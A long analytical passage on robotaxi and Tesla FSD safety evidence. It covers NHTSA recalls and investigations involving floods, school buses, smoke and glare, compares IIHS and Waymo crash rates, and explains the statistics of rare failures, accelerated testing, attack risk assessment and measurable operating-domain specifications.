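The published attacks on production cars tested vehicles with a person at the wheel. Robotaxis drive without one, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged over 270 million miles this way, far more than any laboratory has. Fleet records also cover the whole system, including the maps, the planner and the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck. But no researcher chose the conditions, and outsiders learn only what a company has to report or what someone else happened to film.

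*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the main public source, NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where the cars drive, because the company owns every car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes.

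Many failures do not appear in crash reports. Waymo's school-bus violations caused no collisions, and NHTSA opened its first investigation into them because of media reports. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported its car's encounter with smoke under the terms of a federal exemption programme.

### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but drove on, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The broadcaster WDBO reported that the water carried the car into a waterway in San Antonio and that Waymo paused its service in the city. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day.

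The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads, so the immediate failure was in deciding how to respond to the water, not in detecting it. Waymo left the space for the cause blank.

One possible cause is that the car couldn't tell how deep the water was. Stopping is also risky, because a car that stops in a fast lane for a puddle may get hit from behind. By the formula NIST used, a car at 40 mph needs between 51 and 84 metres to stop on a wet road, depending on its grip. A planner that has to account for both the risk of stopping and water of unknown depth could easily slow the car instead of stopping it, which is the wrong choice in a deep flood.

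Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads likely to flood. These restrictions narrow the operational design domain but don't make the cars better at handling water. They should work for forecast storms, but probably not for a burst water main on a dry day. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development, and it required an amended report.

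### Cars that stopped for a school bus, then left

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then setting off again too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved.

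The fault appeared only when the older and newer features worked together. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Recognition of the bus was not the problem, so a test of stop-sign recognition would have missed the fault, but a closed-loop test that kept the car waiting beside a loading bus might have caught it.

Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September, rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 police citations to the fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district alone documented. The counts differ partly because Waymo included only citations that it attributed to this fault. The first known event led to no citation, and outsiders would not have heard of it without the recall.

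Waymo's school bus violations continued after the update. Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update.

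That is good evidence that violations continued after the fix, but it is only weak evidence that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the query covers almost a year after it. More incidents over the longer period, with a changing number of cars, could still mean fewer per school day. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026.

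At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

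The human helper made the decisive mistake here, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could restart a car that had correctly stopped. The car was empty, so waiting another half-minute would have done almost no harm. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. That does little to excuse the robotaxi, but it gives some idea of how people drive on that street.

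Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what should make a company take its fleet off the road when its cars have demonstrably broken a traffic law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted service within a day. A limit on school hours would have been just as easy to add to the operational design domain, but Waymo would have given up rides every weekday.

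### Smoke without cones

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Firefighters had not put out cones when the car arrived, but later placed some across two of the three lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says its software may fail to detect heavy smoke and respond to it, particularly at emergency scenes.

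This was a perception failure, at least according to Zoox, and the remote worker helped end it. A stored map could not have shown the fire. The cones would have given the car a solid object to recognise, but emergency crews can't always place them before the first car arrives.

Zoox recalled all 105 affected cars and had updated their software by 15 July, less than four weeks after the event. The company found no similar cases, but this is weak evidence that the failure is rare, because the fleet is small and there is no published count of how often the cars meet smoke. Zoox was not the only company whose cars blocked emergency workers. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that, a week before the recall became public, the top US car safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

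### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but it is driver assistance rather than an ADS because the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its record is still relevant because FSD relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA is investigating what happens when visibility is poor.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes two separate failures in an investigation covering nine crashes, one of them fatal. In glare or airborne dust, FSD lost track of vehicles ahead or never detected them. The software that should detect degraded vision and warn the driver either failed to do so or warned only just before impact. A driver who gets no warning may reasonably assume that the car still has a clear view.

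Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and introduced the degradation check as part of that change. It started work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a "photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed it or on which cars.

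The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator thinks this may have led to under-reporting. In March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA's next step, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), resembles a test plan. It asks Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the warning to the driver, and the miles driven each month in each mode. Researchers at Virginia Tech had to measure detection distances on a closed road with detectors they chose themselves. But a regulator can demand the figures for a car that people drive, although it may not publish them.

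### Would a public dataset have helped?

| Case | Stage that failed | Public recordings of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood | Decision to drive on, perhaps without knowing the depth | Flooded roads in FRED, with water labelled but not its depth |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and planning | None of the collections described earlier focuses on loading school buses |
| School bus, January 2026 | Remote worker's answer, which the car accepted | As above |
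| Zoox fire scene | Perception of smoke | Fog, but no collection devoted to smoke |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Perception and the check on its quality | Fog in several collections, glare in very few |

No official document lists a map error as a cause, although Waymo changed its maps after the flood. FRED could have helped test whether a car detects water, but the San Antonio car did detect it. A tester would also have needed the water's depth and a closed-loop run to find out whether the car would stop.

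Public data offered the clearest warning in Tesla's case. The 2021 ACDC paper had already shown that research networks often stayed confident in parts of an image that people found unclear. Those networks weren't Tesla's, and ACDC has no category for glare or dust, but anyone could have used its fog images to test whether a camera system detects when its view is obscured.

The school-bus fault is much harder to test with images. Photographs could show whether a detector finds an extended stop arm, but these cars stopped and then made their error several seconds later, so most had presumably detected something.

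### A child hidden by a queue of cars

A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 involved an occlusion. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that a student got out of the last of five cars queuing near her school and ran across the road between two of them. A Waymo car approaching at 17 mph braked but hit her. According to the NTSB, she had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

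Waymo says that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That reflects well on the car's reactions, but the comparison starts at 17 mph and does not assess whether that speed was sensible beside a school at drop-off time. With emergency braking at 7 m/s², a car takes about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.4 metres to stop from 10 mph. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at such times, so the planner may matter more here than the detector.

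### Crash rates against human drivers

A handful of bad cases can't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates for the two groups from 2021 to 2024. Counting the same kind of event for both was difficult because companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report a dented bumper to the police.

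The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened on private property or during manual driving, and events that weren't crashes, such as a scraped undercarriage. For each of the 736 that remained, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

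Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The mix of cities distorted the total only slightly, even though Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

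Waymo's own studies use more miles and a different human benchmark. They raise the human injury count to allow for the roughly one third of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. An earlier edition of Waymo's data page, covering 220.6 million miles to March 2026, lets readers compare the two methods city by city.

| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS: Waymo / human | Reduction | Waymo's study: Waymo / human | Reduction |
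|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% | 0.57 / 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% | 0.70 / 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% | 0.91 / 2.42 | 62% |
| All cities studied | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% | 0.71 / 3.91 | 82% |

The totals agree almost exactly, but the San Francisco benchmarks differ by a factor of nearly six. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other Bay Area places, while Waymo's concentrates on the dense streets its cars serve. Waymo's approach matches its routes better, but it makes the estimated benefit depend heavily on a statistical adjustment that few readers could check.

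Waymo's September 2026 update, which covers data through June, reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than expected of human drivers. The second figure is based on very few crashes. The March edition reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes than expected, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large benefit, and errors in the benchmark seem unlikely to explain all of it.

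Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reasonably criticises inconsistent reporting, which leaves no common basis for comparison. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports, but this can't show whether any of them crashes more often than people do. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's figures but accepts that they would be more credible if they came from someone else. The IIHS study has since provided an independent analysis, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage.

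The choice of which human drivers to compare robotaxis with is also debatable. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider that a fair picture of how people drive, but not of how well they could drive. Robotaxis may also replace professional drivers more than average ones. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has more serious crashes per mile than New York's for-hire cars, but the newsletter writer Andrew Miller rejects that claim. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car, which lowers injury rates because fewer people can be hurt.

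A more basic problem is that the comparison doesn't break down miles by weather and light, so nobody can calculate crash rates for difficult conditions. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, two happened on wet roads and 26 in the dark. The low wet-road count could mean that the cars handle rain well or that they seldom drive in it. Waymo acknowledges that its cities had no significant snow and that its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Its cars could therefore achieve an 82% reduction across all driving and still perform poorly in a rare condition, such as a flood.

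It is also compatible with repeatedly passing school buses, since a violation without a collision never enters the crash rate.

### Deliberate interference

In the best-known interference with robotaxis, activists in San Francisco in 2023 placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which stopped until someone removed the cones. This physically realizable attack required none of the pattern design used in research on doctored signs. Stopping was a cautious response, but a car that any stranger can stop can block a street or an ambulance.

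There appears to be no confirmed public case of a sticker, false sign or projected image causing a robotaxi to make a driving error on a public road. None of the recalls and investigations described above mentions deliberate tampering as a cause. This may well mean such attacks are very rare. People who want to disrupt a robotaxi have easier methods, and someone who wants to injure a passenger can't be sure a printed pattern will work.

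Crash reports would be a poor way to find out whether someone had tampered with a road sign to mislead a robotaxi. If a car drives past a doctored stop sign and hits nothing, the company has no crash to report under the Standing General Order. If the car does hit something, the company writes the narrative, and it may not know that anyone altered the sign. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had blacked out the entire text. The researchers coded crash type, severity and the vehicle's role, but had no category for tampering. Investigators would need the camera footage, and would have to inspect the sign before rain or a road crew removed the evidence.

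## How test results become an estimate of risk

Fleet records count failures over a known number of miles, but most of the tests described earlier count failures in conditions a researcher chose. Estimating the risk to the public from either count requires some statistics. The simplest case to analyze is a fleet that drives a long way without a failure.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a failure in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of driving m miles without a failure is (1 − p)^m, which is almost exactly e^(−pm) when p is small. After a clean run, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

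e^(−pm) = 0.05, so pm = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ m

A million miles without a failure thus show that the rate is probably below three per million miles, not that it is zero.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million death-free miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The human rate has changed since 2013 but is now back near that level. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025.

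One fleet has now driven that far. Waymo counted 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) reported through March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July and reached roughly 360 million by early December.

Those miles included fatal crashes. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after he hit the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after another car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither death looks like the robotaxi's fault. But the human rate includes every death regardless of fault, so the fleet's count should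 too, and each death raises the number of miles needed.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ m | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ m | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ m | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ m | 711 million |

At its spring 2026 pace, and with no deaths beyond those two, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the start of 2028. The company says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths. Baidu's Apollo Go had announced over 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but Understanding AI notes that the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so outsiders can't use those miles.

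The benchmark also doesn't quite match the fleet's count, because the national rate counts each death once over the miles of all vehicles, while a fleet counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Waymo describes the same mismatch for ordinary crashes, where the US has 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. This mismatch makes the benchmark too strict for robotaxis. But the national rate also includes fast rural roads that city robotaxis rarely use, which probably makes it too lenient.

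Kalra and Paddock's most quoted figures are far larger because they assume small improvements. If a fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 5% improvement, it needs 215 billion. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would have about an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show an improvement over human drivers.

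The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. A new release can add a fault that the earlier miles could not reveal, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Somebody also has to approve each release before it has added any miles to the pool.

### The curse of rarity

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester has seen, not on how many miles the car has driven. To know a rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, a tester needs about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car that fails as often as human drivers do would need to drive 51 million miles to reach that precision for crashes, 125 million for injuries and 8.8 billion for deaths. A safer car would have to drive even farther to produce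 the same number of failures.

Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Almost all driving data contain no dangerous event, so the amount of data needed grows steeply as these events get rarer. They distinguish this from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which every added variable multiplies the number of combinations to test. That second problem is why NIST couldn't test every combination of weather and obstruction in its stop-sign experiment. On the road the two problems compound, because the few dangerous combinations are scattered among a vast number of harmless ones.

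Rarity also makes training harder. If only one sample in a million carries any information about safety, then under Liu and Feng's assumptions the training signal from all the samples has at least a million times the variance of the signal from the useful ones alone. They add that the useful set needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the software can learn which actions prevented a crash.

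Targeted tests help because they produce many more dangerous events per mile. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into the simulated scenes. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like other scenarios drawn from human crashes, these don't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

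### Weighting each condition by its share of miles

A targeted test gives the failure rate in one condition. To get the risk over all driving, the tester has to know how often the car meets that condition:

total risk = sum over all conditions of (share of miles × failure rate in that condition)

Each mile must belong to exactly one condition, so a foggy night can't count under both fog and night. In this invented example there are only two:

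| Condition | Share of miles | Failure rate | Failures per 10 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1 per 10 million miles | 0.99 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1.00 |
| All driving | 100% | 1 per 5 million miles | 1.99 |

Fog is present on 1% of the miles driven and causes half of all failures. An operator who parks the cars in fog gives up 1% of the driving and halves the failure rate. If the same cars, running the same software, moved to a city with fog on 5% of its miles, they would have 5.95 failures per 10 million miles, three times as many as before.

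A tester needs about 300,000 foggy miles without a failure to show that the failure rate in fog is below one per 100,000 miles. If 1% of ordinary driving is in fog, collecting those miles would take 30 million miles of ordinary driving. Testers can avoid the other 99% by seeking out fog or producing it artificially.

Public datasets and testbeds can contribute to the failure-rate column, but the shares have to come from climate records and fleet logs. Waymo's published mileage has no breakdown by weather.

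### Testing danger more often than it occurs

A simulator can mix the conditions in any proportion. If half the simulated miles have fog, the raw failure count will be much too high, but the tester can correct it by giving each failure a weight, equal to the condition's natural share divided by its share of the test. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the weight a likelihood ratio. With 20 million simulated miles and the rates above, the expected result is:

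| Condition | Test miles | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 million | 1 | 0.99 ÷ 0.50 = 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Fog | 10 million | 100 | 0.01 ÷ 0.50 = 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Total | 20 million | 101 | | 3.98 |

The weighted total is 3.98 failures in 20 million miles, which matches the correct rate of about one failure per 5 million miles. The raw count of 101 failures is about 25 times too high.

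The test measures the failure rate in fog precisely, but it doesn't make the total any more certain. The standard error is about 50%, the same as for 20 million miles in natural weather, because half the real risk lies on clear roads and the test still contains only one clear-road failure. To reduce that error, the tester has to find out what makes clear roads dangerous. Suppose nearly all the clear-road failures begin when another car cuts in sharply, which happens once in 10,000 miles. That would mean the car fails in about one cut-in out of 1,000. Simulating 100,000 cut-ins would then give about 100 failures, enough to know the rate to within 20%. If each simulated cut-in lasts a tenth of a mile, the test covers 10,000 miles, whereas natural driving would take a billion miles to produce as many failures, or 100,000 times the distance.

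Real traffic is harder because a dangerous scene involves several moves by several drivers. Suppose drivers make a certain move one time in 1,000 and the simulator makes it one time in ten. Each such move carries a weight of 1/100, so a run with three of them has a weight of 1/1,000,000. With weights this uneven, a handful of runs can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng cite work showing that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which had largely confined the method to simple scenes.

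In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a method for avoiding this problem, called dense reinforcement learning. They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous moves, using only the safety-critical moments in the data. Mcity, the university's test centre, says the method removes the long spans in which other drivers and pedestrians behave as expected. If the simulated cars depart from natural driving only at safety-critical moments, few weights need to be multiplied together, so the estimate stays usable.

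The team tested the method with a real car running Autoware on a highway track and an urban track, with simulated vehicles added around it. The evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than it would have with natural traffic. The result is more than three years old, but it is still good evidence that accelerated tests can yield a crash rate. The test mainly covers the behaviour of other traffic. Because the surrounding cars existed only in software, it is presumably weak evidence about how cameras perform in fog, and it has no bearing on doctored signs. The weights also depend on a model of how people drive. If people run red lights ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated risk from red-light running will be ten times too low.

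Later work has built on the method. A test environment tuned to one car's weaknesses may be inefficient for testing another, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the environment. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the approach as evidence that learning methods can actively expose failures. But it addresses the scarcity of crashes with a "risk field" that gives the software feedback on danger without waiting for a crash.

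This weighting is not possible for every search. The MITRE team made backgrounds with an image generator, and nobody knows how often such backgrounds occur in the real world, so the failures found with them cannot be converted into a failure rate.

### When someone picks the condition

Suppose a tester adds a row to the table for stop signs with an adversarial sticker, and the complete car fails to stop at one in four of them. If cars meet such a sign once in a billion miles, the row adds 0.0025 failures per 10 million miles, which is negligible. If they meet one every million miles, it adds 2.5, more than clear roads and fog combined. Testing the car cannot determine how often cars meet these signs.

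An attack's share also changes over time because it depends on the failure rate, although the formula treats the two as separate quantities. Unlike fog, which doesn't become more common because a car handles it badly, a sticker that works attracts copies, and one that a software update defeats goes out of use.

Average-case reasoning multiplies each condition's failure rate by that condition's share and adds the results. Worst-case reasoning ignores the shares and takes the highest failure rate among the conditions an attacker can create. The two estimates can differ widely, as in the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues. The attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time on average, but an attacker with access to the one vulnerable car could try all six stop-sign stickers on it and keep one of the two that worked every time. For that attacker, the better estimate is close to 100%, although it is based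 on only three runs per sticker.

The confidence limits from the start of this section don't apply to deliberate attacks either. A thousand random patterns without a failure put an upper confidence limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for random patterns. But an attacker doesn't choose patterns at random, and may quickly find one that works by using an optimiser. The true worst case is therefore at least as bad as the worst test result, and may be worse.

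Without limits on the attacker, the worst case is always a disaster. Someone could saw down a stop sign, for example, and human drivers would miss it too. Worst-case reasoning can also lead designers to spend heavily on defending against an attack nobody would bother with, or to accept a defence that makes the car drive worse in ordinary traffic. The tester therefore has to decide which attackers to consider.

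### What can replace frequency

A tester can assess an attack by its cost, the access it requires, the attacker's motive and the harm it would cause, instead of by its frequency. The ratings below are rough judgements about attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Cost | Access | Likely motive | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone on the bonnet | Almost none | A stopped car | Protest, amusement | Blocked street |
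| Sticker that hides a stop sign | Skilled design, then cheap copies | The sign, ideally a matching car to test on | Unclear, since removing the sign is easier | Side-on crash |
| Poster of a false 5 km/h limit | Similar | Any spot the camera can see | Disruption | Traffic jam, rear-end crash |
| False data sent to nearby cars | High skill | A car that shares data with the victim | Targeted harm | Collision, perhaps hard to trace |

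An estimate of the cost of an attack has to account for the first copy of a pattern being expensive and the rest nearly free. The harm can also multiply, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software and a single sticker at a busy junction can affect each one that passes.

There is some evidence on motive. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, over a period in which the fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles, and found one that looked deliberate. An SUV cut the Waymo off, then backed into it twice. A driver who wants to damage a robotaxi evidently doesn't need a printed pattern, which makes sticker attacks less likely. But one case is a poor basis for a forecast, and motives can change quickly after a strike or a well-publicised accident.

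A break-even calculation shows how many encounters with stickered signs would cause as many failures as fog, without a guess at the number of attacks. At the invented rates above, fog causes 20 failures a year in a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's recent pace. If a car runs one in four stickered signs, 80 encounters a year would cause as many. A single sticker on a street that 80 robotaxis use in a day would produce all 80 encounters that day, unless the company noticed, though 80 separate acts of sabotage across a country may seem unlikely. How quickly an operator finds an altered sign and reroutes its cars may therefore matter as much as how well the cars resist the attack.

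### Mistakes in counting

The easiest way to underestimate risk is to count video frames as separate trials. Suppose a car drives up to a stop sign ten times, the camera takes 300 frames on each approach, and the detector never misses. If the frames counted as 3,000 separate trials, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.1%. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test is closer to ten trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with missing one sign in four.

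A standard correction for correlated frames divides the number of frames by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of frames per approach and r is the correlation between them. With k at 300 and r at 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as only about 20 independent ones. Correlation can also exaggerate a failure. On NIST's second real drive, the five detectors missed the sign for about 1.8 seconds, which at 30 frames a second would be 54 misses, all from one person standing in one place. The calculation of a sticker's 20 chances to fail has the same problem.

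Miles driven by different cars can also be dependent, because one fault in shared software or a central server can stop hundreds of cars at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, and robotaxis stopped across the city, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. The 3 ÷ m rule is valid only if each car's miles count as separate evidence, so it doesn't account for such shared faults.

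Treating detector errors as crashes overstates the risk. Suppose a detector misses one sign in 1,000, the rest of the car fails to recover in one of 20 such cases, and cross traffic is in the way one time in 50. The result is one crash per million signs. In the junction experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, about 6% of runs with a missed car ended in a collision. Liu and Feng make a similar mistake when they compare 20 disengagements (early ends to automated driving) per million miles with 1.9 human crashes per million miles and infer that the cars were more than ten times less safe. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Detector scores can also understate the risk, because a perfect score would not have revealed the school-bus fault.

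Leaving out a condition is the hardest mistake to notice, because the sum then includes none of its risk. An unlisted condition that makes up one mile in 100,000, and in which the car fails once every 100 miles, adds as much risk as all the fog in the example. A million-mile test drive would include about ten miles of it and would probably show no failure.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough chance that the next event will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. In the 116 California crashes that Saffary and colleagues sorted, two classes, animals and signs, appear once each. The estimated chance that the main element of the next crash belongs to a class absent from the sample is therefore 2/116, or 1.7%. Their classes are broad, and a finer list would have more classes with a single crash, which would raise the estimate. The method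 also assumes that the next crash comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it can't account for an attacker who devises a new kind of attack.

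## Standards, regulators and the decision to deploy

Once a company knows how often its car fails in fog, it has to decide what to change. Suppose its tests show that the car's confidence in detecting stop signs drops sharply as fog thickens, and its engineers then measure the greatest distance at which the car still recognises a sign reliably. The recognition distances below are invented. The stopping distances come from the formula in NIST's stop-sign experiment, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 for a damp road.

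| Visibility | Sign reliably recognised from | Highest safe speed, in steps of 5 mph | Stopping distance at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 55 m | 40 mph | 51 m |
| 100 m | 35 m | 30 mph | 32 m |
| 50 m | 18 m | 20 mph | 17 m |

The company can retrain the model, add a sensor, keep the cars out of fog, slow them down, or accept the risk.

Retraining makes sense if the model learned mostly from clear images. Training on labelled bad-weather images raised one network's score on ACDC's fog images from 38% to 75%. But training can't restore detail that the camera didn't record. By the usual fog formula, a sign 35 metres away keeps about 35% of its signal when visibility is 100 metres and about 12% when visibility is 50 metres.

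Adding another sensor helps with some objects more than others. Radar works well in fog and could find a stopped car, but it can't read a sign.

Operators can exclude fog from the risk calculation by keeping their cars out of it, provided each car can tell when it is in fog. A dispatcher can cancel rides on a foggy morning, but a car that meets a fog bank halfway through a trip has to detect it and find somewhere safe to stop. A recognition model's own confidence is a poor way to detect fog.

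Slowing down disrupts service less, but a car doing 20 mph on a 40 mph road may get hit from behind. According to the table, 20 mph also leaves less than a metre to spare when visibility is 50 metres, so a careful operator would choose 15 mph. Accepting the risk can be reasonable where fog is rare and the car usually recovers from a missed sign, although the people in the cross traffic have not agreed to it.

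A company could combine several of these. It might limit the car to 30 mph when visibility falls to 100 metres, stop service below that, and retrain the model for the next release.

### Putting the limit in numbers

That rule only works if "fog" has a measurable meaning. The international standard ISO 34503 provides a hierarchy of terms for writing an operational design domain (ODD). iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* lists safety cases among the standard's uses. An ODD can still be vague. According to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists "moderate" fog among the conditions in which its Cybercab robotaxi operates. Two engineers could easily disagree about whether fog with 100 metres of visibility is moderate.

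In 2021 NIST proposed the Operating Envelope Specification (OES), a structured description of the driving environment that people and software can use in calculations. The operational design domain (ODD) records what the designers intended. Ed Griffor of NIST explained at a conference on automated transport that the OES adds measurements of the environment, from which testers can derive scenarios and acceptance criteria. A safety assessor, a road owner deciding whether a street is suitable, or the car itself could use the same description.

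In a 2024 report, NIST paired the OES with behaviour specifications, which state measurably what a feature should do, and worked through automatic emergency braking as an example. For the invented car in fog, the two might look like this:

| Item | Ordinary ODD wording | Measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Light fog | Visibility of at least 100 m, averaged over one minute |
| Road | Wet roads allowed | Friction of at least 0.5 |
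| Speed | Reduced in fog | At most 30 mph when visibility is below 200 m |
| Behaviour | Obeys stop signs | Recognises the sign from at least 35 m and stops before the line |

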